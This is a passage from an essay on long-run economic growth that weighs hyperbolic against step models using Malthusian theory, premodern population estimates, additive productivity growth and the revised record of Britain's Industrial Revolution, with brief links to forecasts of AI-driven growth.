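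Once factories open, labour and capital move into them, and the fixed supply of land matters less and less. Living standards begin to rise, and the economy gradually approaches the steady growth described by the standard model of the economist Robert Solow.

English data support the Malthusian part well. Hansen and Prescott found that the real wage in 1264 was the same as its average for 1750 to 1800. Between 1410 and 1510, after the Black Death, population was about a third below its trend and the real wage was more than 50% above normal, as the theory predicts when fewer people share the same land. US data fit the prediction that land loses importance. Farmland was worth 88% of a year's GDP in 1870 and 9% in 1990.

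Hansen and Prescott wrote that the transition is "inevitable". The abstract of the published version states more clearly that this depends on positive growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). Their model has factory productivity rising steadily for centuries before anybody builds a factory, and doesn't explain why. It also leaves out institutions that might stop people adopting new technology. Their result is that people will eventually use factory techniques if those techniques keep improving. Anyone who doubts that an industrial revolution had to happen can reject the assumption of continued improvement.

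### Schooling, smaller families and the broken link

In *Population, Technology, and Growth*, Galor and Weil (1997) mainly try to explain why technology improves and why birth rates fell. They divide history into three regimes and derive the changes between them from parents' choices. In the Malthusian regime, technological progress is slow. In the post-Malthusian regime, progress is faster and population growth absorbs only part of the extra output. In the modern regime, population growth is moderate or even negative, and income per person rises quickly.

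Galor and Weil start from Kremer's link between population and ideas. They add that progress also depends on education, and that faster progress makes education more valuable, because a changing economy rewards people who can learn new methods. Parents have limited time and money, so they must choose between having many children and educating a few. While progress is slow, schooling brings little return, and parents who become better off mostly have more children. Progress speeds up gradually as the population grows, until schooling becomes worthwhile. Education then speeds up progress further, which raises the return to schooling again. Eventually parents have fewer children and educate them more, and the demographic transition begins.

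British figures that Hansen and Prescott took from Maddison roughly match the three regimes.

| Period | Change in output per hour | Change in population |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1780 | +2% | +32% |
| 1820–1870 | +78% | +48% |
| 1960–1989 | +128% | +9% |

In the first period, almost all growth in output was population growth. In the last, output per hour more than doubled in 29 years while the population hardly grew. After the demographic transition, extra output no longer brings extra people, so Kremer's feedback loop stops accelerating growth. Research can still expand for a time if a larger share of people go to university and become researchers, or if more countries start doing research. But those shares cannot exceed 100%, so raising them can only postpone the effect of a population that has stopped growing.

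Economists disagree about what started the fall in births. Galor (2012), in *Fertility and Growth*, dates the start of the worldwide decline to the end of the nineteenth century and compares the proposed triggers, which include the return to schooling, falling child mortality and rising wages for women. More than one could have operated at once, and the pattern in the table would look much the same whichever mattered most.

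Galor later developed these ideas into what he calls unified growth theory. In his restatement, the theory also uses forces from the distant past to explain why some countries are rich and others poor. Collins, in *Galor's Unified Growth Theory*, admired how well the parts fitted together but was sceptical of unified models because they may try to explain too much. This worry is reasonable, since if one mechanism has to account for thousands of years of stagnation, the industrial revolution, the fall in births and present-day inequality, a failure in one place can be put down to special local conditions.

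### Whether an industrial revolution was inevitable

Charles Jones, the economist who described the steadiness of US growth, addressed this in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001). According to Roodman, Jones went further than anyone else in fitting such a model to historical data, using population and output per person from 25,000 BC onwards. He found that the two main forces were the same feedback between population and ideas, and better institutions for rewarding innovation, such as property rights. In his simulations, the rising share of output going to inventors was arguably the most important factor in the move to modern growth.

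This makes the industrial revolution much less automatic than it is for Hansen and Prescott. A growing population may have made some take-off likely sooner or later, but its date depended on institutions that people could have set up earlier, later or not at all. Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura gave chance an even larger part in their 1990 model, which has two stable states, one poor and one rich. An economy can therefore stay poor indefinitely unless luck or some outside change moves it out. Roodman lists thirteen papers that explain the industrial revolution with two kinds of production or investment. They cannot all have identified the main cause, but most try to reproduce the same event, so economists have little evidence for choosing between them.

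### New models of eras

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) extends this approach to AI, using a framework from the economist Jakub Growiec and colleagues that divides production into hardware and software. Hardware is whatever performs physical action, including machines and human muscle. Software is the information that directs the action, and it comes from human thought or computer programs. The amount of digital software depends on technology, algorithmic efficiency and the quantity of computing power. Growiec has also written about history as a series of eras, with a digital era following the industrial one.

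Production in this framework needs both hardware and software, so the scarcer one limits output. As long as people must do some of the thinking, human thought is the limit, and long-run growth depends on making the remaining human tasks more productive. This would be true even if 99% of essential tasks were automated. If machines can do everything, that limit disappears, and the long-run growth rate becomes proportional to the growth rate of computing power and robots. Full automation therefore plays the same role as factories in Hansen and Prescott's model, because it removes dependence on an input that people cannot quickly increase.

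Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, describes changes of era as phase transitions, much as Henry Adams did in 1909. Boris Dolgonosov's equation is

dv/dt = a × v² × (1 − b × v) − c × v

Here v is the rate at which a civilisation produces knowledge, and a measures how much existing knowledge helps to create more. The coefficient b represents limits on resources and the environment, and c represents knowledge lost to obsolescence, false information and resistance to new ideas. Without b and c, v grows hyperbolically, but with them the outcome depends on the ratio bc/a and the starting rate. If the ratio is above a quarter, knowledge production always falls to zero. If it is 0.05, production also falls to zero in a civilisation that starts at 5% of its maximum rate, 1/b, but rises to about 95% of that maximum in one that starts at 10%.

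This model allows collapse, which the usual sequence of farming, industry and AI leaves out. But it represents AI only as a change in the coefficients, and the equation does not determine the size of that change. Dolgonosov applied the model to international patent filings, and wrote that the data needed to calibrate the version in which AI changes the coefficients rapidly do not yet exist.

### Stage theories with equations

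The library catalogue EconBiz files Hansen and Prescott's published paper under "stages of growth model", and the label is fair. In their model, an economy develops towards higher incomes through two periods in a fixed order, with a cause that moves it from the first to the second. The model also has an end point as permanent as Comte's positive state, because steady growth continues forever once it has begun. The same is broadly true of Galor and Weil's three regimes.

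Both models have a tested mechanism, but neither predicts an AI age. Their last transition is in the past, and nothing in their equations leads to another. Hanson does expect another age, and his forecast relies the most on history, but he has no established cause for the earlier changes. Combining a tested mechanism with a forecast of an AI age requires a new assumption, such as full automation in *The Economics of p(doom)*.

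The equations improve on the older theories mainly by making the cause measurable. Marx gave no way to tell in advance how much room a social order had left for its productive forces. Hansen and Prescott's condition instead uses wages, the cost of capital and the productivity of factories, which economists can at least try to estimate. The model also has implications it was not designed to produce, such as the falling value of farmland, that could have turned out wrong.

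The conclusions of these models still depend on assumptions that may be false. Hansen and Prescott get an inevitable industrial revolution by assuming steady progress in factories, while Becker, Murphy and Tamura get one that needs luck under different assumptions. Hansen and Prescott's condition suggests that to predict an AI transition, an economist would need to measure the cost of producing goods using only machines and computers, relative to the cost of producing them with workers. If the first keeps falling relative to the second, the same reasoning predicts a switch, and the date depends on how far apart the two costs are and how fast the gap is closing.

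## Whether premodern data can settle the question

The smooth model and the step model disagree most about the period between the spread of farming and about 1700. The growth rate rose slowly throughout this period if growth was hyperbolic, but stayed nearly constant once farming had overtaken hunting if Hanson is right. Good figures for those millennia would help a lot in deciding between the two models. The existing figures are mostly educated guesses about population, and the people who made them often had to assume a pattern of growth first.

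### How economists built the long series

The population figures for the earliest dates come from a short series that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in *Scientific American* in 1960. He put the number of humans at 125,000 in 1 million BC, 1 million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. Such figures come from multiplying an assumed density by an assumed area. For 300,000 BC, Deevey assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre across 85 million square kilometres, which gives about 1 million.

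Hanson preferred a newer estimate by Kenneth Weiss, who put the population at half a million at some point between 1 million and 500,000 BC. Roodman found that multiplying Weiss's density by his area gives 9.65 million. He wrote to Weiss, who readily assumed that his paper contained a mistake. If 9.65 million were right, the world would have had more than twice as many people then as in 10,000 BC. Hanson's hunting mode has only two data points before 10,000 BC, and in that case the population would have shrunk between the later one and the start of farming.

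Kremer and Roodman both relied on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) for population figures from 10,000 BC to 1900. The atlas puts world population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500.

Income is harder to estimate. Maddison's figures start at $467 a person in the year 1, followed by $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. To go further back, DeLong used a link he had found between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he applied this ratio to population growth back to 1 million BC. Roodman objects that the ratio comes from a time when economies were escaping the Malthusian pattern, so it may not hold for earlier periods. DeLong's method also failed a check against the figures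 Maddison later published. It gives $404 for the year 1, $494 for 1000 and $512 for 1500, a large rise followed by a small one, whereas Maddison has a slight fall followed by a large rise.

DeLong calculated early incomes from population growth, so his series cannot provide independent evidence that the two rose together.

Roodman dropped this method and assumed $400 a person, roughly subsistence, for 10,000 BC and everything earlier. For dates before 1500 that lie between Maddison's estimates, he assumed that income rose and fell with population. That assumption is probably wrong for the Black Death. In his series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, but historians think average income in Europe rose after the plague.

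In the finished series, income per person rises by about 17% between 10,000 BC and the year 1, while population rises more than fortyfold. Early output is therefore population multiplied by a nearly constant number, which helps explain why Roodman got almost the same scale effect, about 0.55, from output and from population. Testing a growth model on premodern output is in effect testing it on premodern population.

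### Where the population figures come from

Many economists have used the atlas as data. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the Yale economic historian Timothy Guinnane argues that they should not, because we have only a rough idea of the population of most of the world before 1500. Even the best-studied totals could be far off before modern censuses, which began in the late eighteenth century and became common only in the nineteenth.

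McEvedy and Jones did not hide this. They joked that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." They wrote that they had nothing on which to base a calculation for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, and then gave totals for it anyway. For Burma they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, and their figures go back to 400 BC. Guinnane worked out four ways in which they filled such gaps:

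- They started from the first census and worked backwards, often in round steps. In their figures, England gained exactly 750,000 people between 1600 and 1650 and another 750,000 by 1700.
- They gave similar countries the same growth. Afghanistan has half the population of Iran in every year before 1900, and 35% of countries grew by an identical percentage between the years 1 and 1000.
- They judged how many people an economy of a certain kind could support.
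- They chose totals that suited a curve. They set the world total for the year 1 about 100 million below the usual figure for 1000 because it then fitted better on the exponential curve that, in their view, everyone accepted.

Economists who use population as a stand-in for output are therefore partly recovering what McEvedy and Jones already believed about each economy. The problem is worse for those who use it to find the shape of long-run growth, because McEvedy and Jones assumed a shape in their atlas.

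Other sources offer little independent support. Maddison took many of his early population figures from the atlas, and Guinnane found that Maddison had changed only 23% of them for the year 1000 and 40% for 1500. Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, according to Roodman, but the estimators copied and adjusted one another's numbers. Independent errors in country figures would partly cancel in a world total, but the errors aren't independent when one country's figures are copied from its neighbour's.

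Better population estimates are possible where records survive. The historians Tony Wrigley and Roger Schofield started from the English census of 1841 and used births, deaths and estimated migration to calculate the population in each year back to 1541. Most of the world has no such records. For North America north of Mexico City before European contact, early twentieth-century estimates ranged from 1.2 million to 18 million, and decades of research have narrowed the range only to 1.2–6.1 million.

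HYDE, a population database that climate modellers use, gives error ranges for its figures. The ranges are plus or minus 100% for 10,000 BC, 75% for the year 1, 25% for 1700, 5% for 1900 and 1% from 2000. HYDE doesn't give the probability that the true number falls within them. Roodman used these ranges to give his most ancient observations a third of the weight of the modern ones.

An error of that size in one figure can reverse the result. The table keeps the atlas's totals for 10,000 BC and 1500 and changes only the total for the year 1, which stays well inside the 75% range in every row.

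| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time from 10,000 BC to the year 1 | Doubling time from the year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million, a third below the atlas | 2,070 years | 790 years |
| 170 million, the atlas | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 230 million, roughly Maddison's figure | 1,710 years | 1,690 years |
| 255 million, half above the atlas | 1,670 years | 2,030 years |

Under the atlas's population estimate for the year 1, growth sped up after that date, as the hyperbolic model requires. Under Maddison's estimate, the growth rate stayed the same, as a single farming mode would suggest. If the true population was 50% larger than the atlas's estimate, growth slowed down. The result depends on this estimate, and McEvedy and Jones chose theirs partly because of the curve it produced.

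### Growth before 1700

Ben Garfinkel reached a similar view of the sources in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, posted in 2020. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier, and concluded that we know little about premodern growth rates. Growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend.

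He also asked what the figures would imply if they were accurate. He fitted the hyperbolic equation to population from 10,000 BC to 1700 and got a confidence interval for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Exponential growth (B = 0) lies inside this interval, and Roodman's estimate of 0.55 lies just above it. Kremer's value of about 1 is far outside, so it must depend heavily on data from after 1700.

The result also depends on how much weight each period gets. When Garfinkel weighted periods by their length, B was clearly above zero, but mostly because of the five thousand years from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when population hardly grew. Without that observation, B was not clearly above zero until about the time of the Industrial Revolution. The step model also predicts slow growth before farming and faster growth after it, so this observation doesn't favour either model.

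Garfinkel objects that a single jump in the growth rate can produce a positive B in Kremer's regressions. If growth had been zero before 1700 and a steady 2% afterwards, a regression on the whole period would show faster growth when the population was larger, even though there was no feedback.

In the discussion below the post, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether it exceeds 0, since any positive B makes growth hyperbolic. Garfinkel accepted this as a fair criticism. He said that with perfect data he would call growth up to 1700 hyperbolic only if B were not significantly below 0.5. The interval for B from his data is too wide to exclude either 0 or nearly 0.5, so the data can't answer Roodman's question.

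He also replied that a good test looks at the errors as well as the fit, because any curve fits any data if the errors can take any form. If growth jumped, a smooth curve's errors will have the same sign for long stretches, which a careful statistician will notice. Kremer checked his errors for such patterns. This reply answers Garfinkel's invented example, but it also counts against Roodman's own model, whose errors come in runs of a century and then of several decades.

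### Population estimates from radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can estimate ancient populations without the atlas. Living things absorb carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate after they die, so laboratories can date old charcoal and bone. If more people leave more remains, the number of dated remains from each century shows roughly how a region's population changed. Garfinkel collected studies that apply this method to particular regions, including China.

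Most of the curves show a short, steep rise, which the researchers often link to the start of intensive farming in the region. Afterwards the population stays roughly flat or falls. Average growth over the few thousand years around each rise roughly matched the conventional estimates for 1 to 1500. Garfinkel considered this the best-grounded evidence available and thought it slightly unfavourable to hyperbolic growth.

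The curves fit neither model well. After the rise, a population's growth should keep speeding up under hyperbolic growth and continue at a steady rate under Hanson's farming mode. But both models describe the world total, and regions that started farming at different dates could add up to a much smoother curve than any one region's. Roodman liked this part of Garfinkel's work best because it suggested that farming brought distinct accelerations in different places.

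Estimating past population by counting radiocarbon-dated remains has serious weaknesses. Older remains are more likely to have rotted or washed away, so the count would rise towards the present even if the population had been constant. Researchers correct for this, but they have to estimate the rate of loss. The amount of carbon-14 in the air has also varied, which makes dates bunch together in some centuries. People who settle in villages may leave more durable remains than people who move around, so a change in the way of life can look like a change in population.

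Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this last problem in the same discussion and did not trust the dates to track changes in growth. When he fitted curves to simulated populations that grew smoothly apart from random shocks, the results often looked like two growth periods joined together. He also suspected that the researchers had placed the start of intensive farming wherever the curve began to rise. Garfinkel could not rule this out, and he estimated a one in three chance that the radiocarbon evidence is almost useless for choosing between the two models.

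### Simple curves and complicated histories

Christiano accepted that the population figures for 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, because an error of a factor of 1.5 in the estimate for the year 1 would overturn any conclusion about growth. He thought discarding them removed evidence from both sides. The apparent acceleration after the year 1 had supported the smooth model, while slower medieval growth than the model implies had been one of the main pieces of evidence against it.

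He argued that with so little data, the starting assumptions matter more, and that they favour the smooth model. A history of three exponential periods has more parameters than a hyperbola, and each could have taken many values. Any particular version of it therefore starts out less probable than a particular hyperbola, and has to fit noticeably better to become the more probable of the two.

He also thought that three exponential periods fit the years since 1500 very badly, even though those years have the best figures. World growth climbed unevenly, from about 0.5% a year in the eighteenth century to about 5% in the 1960s, with a dip between 1913 and 1950, rather than jumping from one constant rate to another. Hanson's model can match this only because an extra parameter stretches the move to industry over more than four centuries, and Christiano counted such flexibility against a model.

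Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few hundred years need not look like the sum of two exponentials. Part of the surge after 1500 may also have been a one-off, because maize and potatoes from the Americas reached Europe, Africa and Asia and fed many more people. The figures are uncertain even for this period. In the 1970s, scholars' estimates of China's population at the time still differed by up to 15%. Garfinkel is right that data since 1500 cannot distinguish a long trend from one drawn-out transition. But a transition with no specified length or shape would fit almost any record, so his version is much harder to test than Hanson's.

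Garfinkel expected a break mainly because farming societies ran on muscle, wind and wood, had few literate people and did almost no organised research, while industrial societies differ in all these respects. Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, since the factors would produce gradual change unless something made them change together. Garfinkel said that they did change within the same few centuries, whether or not anyone can explain why. He considered the two accounts at least comparably plausible, but did not think the break was clearly the better one.

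Roodman moved further from the smooth model than Christiano did. When he fitted it to world output up to 1700, it assigned only about a 10% probability to growth as fast as the world achieved by 1820. This is mild evidence on its own, but Roodman took the overall pattern to mean that growth may be best seen as episodic, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. He still wanted a simple set of equations that produces episodes. Hansen and Prescott's model covers only one, the switch to factories.

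### The well-measured period

Figures from the nineteenth century onward are good enough to show how the richest countries grew. Roodman gives an average of 1.7% a year for growth in American income per person since 1820, a rate that raises income about 29-fold in two centuries. With a scale effect of 0.55, that rise in income would have made the growth rate more than six times as high, but the rate barely changed.

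World growth sped up until about 1970, but part of this came from poorer countries adopting techniques that others already used. That kind of growth slows as they catch up, as it did in Japan. The step model predicts a steady rate like America's within an industrial mode, except in Hanson's preferred version, where growth is still rising.

Newer work suggests that productivity has not even kept growing at a constant rate. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2022) compares two forecasts of American total factor productivity (TFP) that use only data from 1947 to 1983. One assumes that TFP rises by a constant percentage each year, and the other that it rises by a constant amount. By 2019 the constant-percentage forecast is much too high, while the constant-amount forecast is close.

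If US total factor productivity (TFP) is set at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 a year. That gain amounted to 2.5% growth in 1947, 1.25% forty years later, when TFP had doubled, and 1% after sixty years. If growth is additive, the slowdown in American productivity growth that has long puzzled economists needs no special explanation, because a constant gain is a smaller percentage of a larger base.

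Income per person rises by a larger amount each year, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more machines. Its percentage growth still falls slowly towards zero.

In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) formally tested the additive model against the constant-percentage model. (Callum Jones of the US Federal Reserve is not the Charles Jones who describes steady 2% growth.) They used American data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942 to 1946. From each date, they used both models to forecast TFP ten years ahead, estimating the current trend from earlier data. They then scored each model by the probability it had given to what happened. They began by giving the constant-percentage model a 90% chance of being right. The evidence up to 1960 was inconclusive, but by about 1980 the additive model's probability was near 100%, and it stayed there apart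 from a dip in the 2000s.

The additive model also did better in most of 23 countries, though Ireland was a notable exception. TFP in South Korea and Taiwan rose in nearly straight lines even during their fastest growth, and the evidence from China was ambiguous. Jones and colleagues claim only that a straight line is a useful approximation. Curves that bend upwards less sharply than an exponential could also fit.

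Additive productivity growth is hard to reconcile with Hanson's equations, in which each mode grows at a constant percentage rate, because adding constant amounts gradually lowers that rate. But the additive pattern still has steps. In the American data, the yearly gain more than tripled between the 1930s and about 1950, from about 0.02 to 0.07 of the 1890 level of TFP. For earlier centuries, Philippon used British income per person and found one break between 1650 and 1700 and another around 1830. Growth adds constant amounts between breaks, which he connects with technologies that many industries can use, such as electricity. His history therefore has three steps since 1650, while accounts that lead up to an AI age usually have one.

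A jump around 1930 followed by slowly falling percentages can also look like steady growth. The average over the whole period is near the 2% that Charles Jones describes.

Additive growth seems to contradict the hyperbolic model, but the contradiction is not complete. Garfinkel pointed out that Kremer's feedback still works when existing technology gives no help at all to new invention. The argument takes three steps:

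1. If each person adds the same amount to technology every year, the total yearly gain is proportional to population, P.
2. In a Malthusian economy where labour accounts for two thirds of output and land for one third, technology must rise in proportion to P^(1/3) to feed a population of P.
3. The percentage growth of technology is then proportional to P / P^(1/3), which is P^(2/3), and population grows at a rate proportional to this.

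The scale effect is therefore two thirds, close to Roodman's 0.55. Under the same rule, growth would be additive if the number of inventors stayed constant and hyperbolic if it grew.

Rich countries have greatly increased the number of people doing research since the 1930s, yet the yearly gain in American total factor productivity has hardly changed since about 1950. If each researcher had stayed as productive, the gain would have grown. Economists usually conclude that ideas are getting harder to find, which weakens the feedback.

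Roodman thinks the feedback could survive falling returns to research. In his model, one exponent measures how existing technology affects the return on research spending. He estimated it at about −3 from American data for 1930 to 2015, which means that when technology doubles, a dollar of research adds only an eighth as much as before. In his worked example, a standstill remains unstable unless the exponent falls below −9, where each doubling would cut the return to less than 1/512. But this holds only if extra output keeps increasing every other input, including population. Falling birth rates broke the link between output and population, which may be why modern growth looks steady.

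### What both models still allow

Errors in the data weaken the historical case for both models, but they don't show that growth must stay slow. A hyperbolic model with any positive B eventually implies enormous growth, and the premodern data can't rule out a positive B. The step model also implies enormous growth if there is another step like the earlier ones. Garfinkel, who doubts the smooth trend, noted that someone who knows only that the growth rate has jumped twice should think another jump more likely than not, though the exact probability depends on that person's prior assumptions.

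Christiano thought the long-run record supported only a "maybe, maybe not". He still considered this an important result, because many people assume without argument that the future will resemble the last few decades. To reach a firmer conclusion, he looked at what was happening in technology.

Roodman went further, arguing that giving his model even a tiny weight makes the expected value of future output infinite, because the model allows infinite output. The calculation is correct but a poor guide, since the result is the same whether the weight is 50% or one in a billion. Probabilities are more useful. Someone who gives the hyperbolic model a 5% chance of being right, and accepts its median date of 2047 for infinite output, should put the chance of an explosion by then at about 2.5%. That is too high to ignore, but it depends almost entirely on the 5%, which the premodern data cannot supply.

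The additive model forecasts much slower growth, even if AI brought a break as large as the one that began in about 1930. Such a break would make the yearly gain in TFP three and a half times as big. American TFP growth would rise from about 1% to 3.5% a year, and growth in output per hour would rise to about 5% once investment had caught up. Both rates would then start to fall again. Growth this fast would be extraordinary by the standards of the last two centuries, but it is far below the 30% a year that economists call explosive growth, and further still from Hanson's doubling in weeks.

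## Rostow's take-off and the measured Industrial Revolution

World output figures for the centuries before 1700 are too poor to show whether growth moved in steps, but England's records are much better. Wage accounts, tithe payments and parish registers let economists estimate English wages, population and output back to the thirteenth century. Britain was the first country to industrialise and the main example in Rostow's stage theory, which made a numerical claim about the past.

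Rostow (1960), in *The Stages of Economic Growth*, offered this theory as an alternative to Marx and gave his book the subtitle "A Non-Communist Manifesto". Walt Rostow was an American economic historian who later became national security adviser to President Lyndon Johnson. He placed every society in one of five stages:

- In a traditional society, people do not apply modern science regularly, which puts a ceiling on output per person.
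- While the preconditions for take-off develop, farming and transport improve, banks appear, and a central state takes power from regional landowners.
- During the take-off, which lasts two or three decades, investment roughly doubles as a share of income and growth becomes the society's "normal condition".
- In the drive to maturity, which takes about forty more years, modern technology spreads to nearly all industries.
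- In the age of high mass consumption, ordinary families buy cars and household appliances.

Rostow thought it impossible to predict what would follow his fifth stage. He noticed that Americans were choosing larger families over more appliances, but decided that one country's baby boom was too little evidence for a sixth stage.

Rostow dated Britain's take-off to the two decades after 1783, Germany's to the third quarter of the nineteenth century and Japan's to the last quarter. He thought India and China had begun theirs in the 1950s. In his theory each country passes through the stages separately, so it has many cases, while Toffler's and Kurzweil's theories have only one, the history of the world.

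Rostow's 1959 article, also called *The Stages of Economic Growth*, explains why he expected growth to come in stages. New industries grow fastest early on and then slow down, so at any time a few "leading sectors" sustain growth across the whole economy. The character of the economy changes as new leading sectors replace old ones.

### The test of the investment claim

Rostow's most testable claim was that investment rises during the take-off from about 5% of national income to 10% or more. Suppose a country needs £3.50 of new machines, buildings and roads to produce an extra £1 a year. If it invests 5% of its income, output grows by about 1.4% a year, and population growth can match that, leaving income per person no higher. If it invests 10%, output grows by about 2.9% a year and income per person rises. The rise in investment also has to be fast, because one spread over a century would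 not mark a separate stage.

Simon Kuznets, who had doubted Schumpeter's long waves, was Rostow's most important critic. In *Notes on the Take-Off* (1963), he regretted that Rostow had not spelled out what distinguishes modern growth from older kinds. Deaver's thesis, *An Empirical Examination of W. W. Rostow's Historical Stages of Economic Development* (1970), reports that Kuznets wanted every stage to have measurable features that no other stage shares. Rostow's take-off failed this requirement because much of what he included in it had already happened during his preconditions stage.

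Kuznets also collected the available figures on net investment as a share of national product. Few start well before the take-off, but the English ones start in 1700.

| Country | Rostow's take-off | Net investment as a share of national product |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (England and Wales before 1800) | 1783–1802 | 4% in 1700–40, 5.5% in 1740–70, 6.5% in 1770–1800, 10% only in the 1860s |
| Germany | 1850–73 | 8.4% in the 1850s, 11.6% in the 1870s |
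| Sweden | 1868–90 | 5.5% in the 1860s, 10% only in the 1930s |
| Japan | 1878–1900 | 6.7% in 1887–96, still below 10% at the First World War |
| Argentina | From 1935 | Well above 10% for most of 1900–30, below 10% in the 1930s, 11.5% in 1945–54 |

Canada's figures largely matched Rostow's expectations. The American series starts in 1869, after the supposed take-off, so it could not test the claim. Kuznets called the evidence inconclusive, but it gave Rostow very little support. In Britain, the rise he expected within twenty years took about a century.

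Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, whose 1962 book laid the statistical foundations for this period of British history, found a somewhat faster rise. Investment rose from about 5% of national income before the 1780s to 7% by the 1800s and 9% or 10% during the railway booms of the 1830s and 1840s. The increase still took about fifty years, and the railways that finally produced it came a generation after the take-off was supposed to have ended.

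Rostow did not concede, and in his *Reflections on the Debate as of 1990* he pointed out that Kuznets had accepted in 1971 that the start of modern growth could be dated, and had given dates for eight countries that were close to Rostow's. He presented this as a retreat by Kuznets on the central points, including investment. But Rostow was defending his own theory, and modern growth can have a datable start without investment doubling in twenty years.

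### Missing preconditions

The order of Rostow's stages was a separate problem. In a review that Deaver summarises, the historian J. H. Habakkuk observed that a precondition must at least come first. In England, however, the main changes in farming and transport came during the acceleration of growth. In Russia, the relevant changes in farming came late in the decade after the take-off had started. Habakkuk concluded that these changes were part of the acceleration and needed explaining along with it.

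Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard, argued that countries that industrialized late found substitutes for the supposed preconditions they lacked. Early British manufacturers could rely on their own fortunes and reinvested profits. German firms had less private wealth to draw on, so large banks supplied long-term capital. Russia in the 1890s lacked such banks, so the state raised the money through taxes and spent it on railways and industrial orders.

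Gerschenkron still found sudden industrial spurts, and they tended to be sharper in countries that were more backward when they started. His evidence counts against a fixed sequence of stages but supports discontinuous growth, at least in countries that could borrow technology. Britain had no more advanced country to copy, which makes it a better comparison for AI than Russia or Japan.

### The revisions of British growth

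Deane and Cole's investment figures weakened Rostow's case, but their growth figures supported it. In their series, industrial output and income per person began to rise quickly at the end of the eighteenth century.

The economic historian C. Knick Harley challenged this picture in 1982 with a new index of industrial production. Cotton output grew about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, while most industries grew by 40% to 200%, so the total depended heavily on how much weight cotton received. An earlier index by Walther Hoffmann had assigned industries with no data the average growth of the others, which doubled the effective weights of cotton and iron from 6% to 12% each. With corrected weights, Harley found that industry grew by only 1.5% to 1.7% a year between 1770 and 1815. Nicholas Crafts reached similar conclusions in 1985, and the two later combined their estimates. Crafts (2021), in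 *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, reviewed the later research and concluded that growth accelerated gradually, without a take-off.

Slower growth during the Industrial Revolution also means that Britain must have been richer before it. In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and co-authors published annual estimates of output from 1270 to 1870. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) extended these estimates to 1913 and divided them into periods of steady growth. Output per person hardly grew before 1663, apart from a one-off rise of 36% at the time of the Black Death. It then grew by 0.84% a year until 1707, 0.27% until 1822 and 1.03% after that.

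These rates imply that output per person rose by about 45% in the 44 years before 1707, but by only about 36% in the next 115 years, which include Rostow's whole take-off. Part of the reason is that population barely grew in the late seventeenth century but grew very fast from the late eighteenth, so more people had to share the same land.

Crafts and Mills chose their break dates by eye, guided by Broadberry's narrative. Another team that allowed two breaks dated them to 1582 and 1853. When Crafts and Mills instead let the trend vary continuously, yearly fluctuations were too large for them to distinguish statistically between trend growth in different periods. The narrow margins of error around their four growth rates therefore depend on assuming that growth was steady between breaks.

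Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used a method that did not need estimates of output. Their starting point was the relation between wages and population in a farming economy:

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

With a fixed amount of land, more workers push wages down, and α measures how strongly. The Black Death cut the population for reasons unrelated to wages, which makes it possible to estimate α. Any change in wages that population cannot explain must then come from productivity. English population fell by half between 1300 and 1450 while wages rose, and both later reversed. By 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels, so productivity could hardly have changed. After that, wages and population began to rise together.

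In the full version of their model, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, grew by 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and grew by 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. Growth therefore began almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and which many economists credit with starting it. Gregory Clark's rival series showed productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues found that an important part of the disagreement came from an error in Clark's series, which created a false drop of about a fifth in the 1540s.

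The table shows growth rates from the main revisions. The total output figures come from Crafts's growth accounts, which split growth into contributions from capital, labour and productivity.

| Measure | Period | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person (Crafts and Mills) | 1270–1663 | 0.03 |
| | 1663–1707 | 0.84 |
| | 1707–1822 | 0.27 |
| | 1822–1913 | 1.03 |
| Income per person (Harley) | 1770–1815 | 0.33 |
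| | 1815–1841 | 0.86 |
| Productivity (Bouscasse and colleagues) | 1250–1600 | 0 |
| | 1600–1800 | 0.2 |
| | 1810–1860 | 0.5 |
| Total output (Crafts) | 1760–1780 | 0.6 |
| | 1780–1831 | 1.7 |
| | 1831–1873 | 2.4 |
| | 1873–1899 | 2.1 |
| | 1899–1913 | 1.4 |

The figures for total output support Rostow's date best. Output would have doubled in about 115 years at the growth rate of 1760–80, and in about 41 years at the rate of 1780–1831. But productivity growth accounted for only 0.3 percentage points of the 1.7% annual growth in 1780–1831, and most of the rest came from additional workers and capital. In Crafts's 1985 accounts, which divide the years differently, output grew 1% a year in 1760–1800, 2% in 1801–31 and 2.5% in 1831–60. The acceleration was large, but it took at least two generations.

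### The case for a real break

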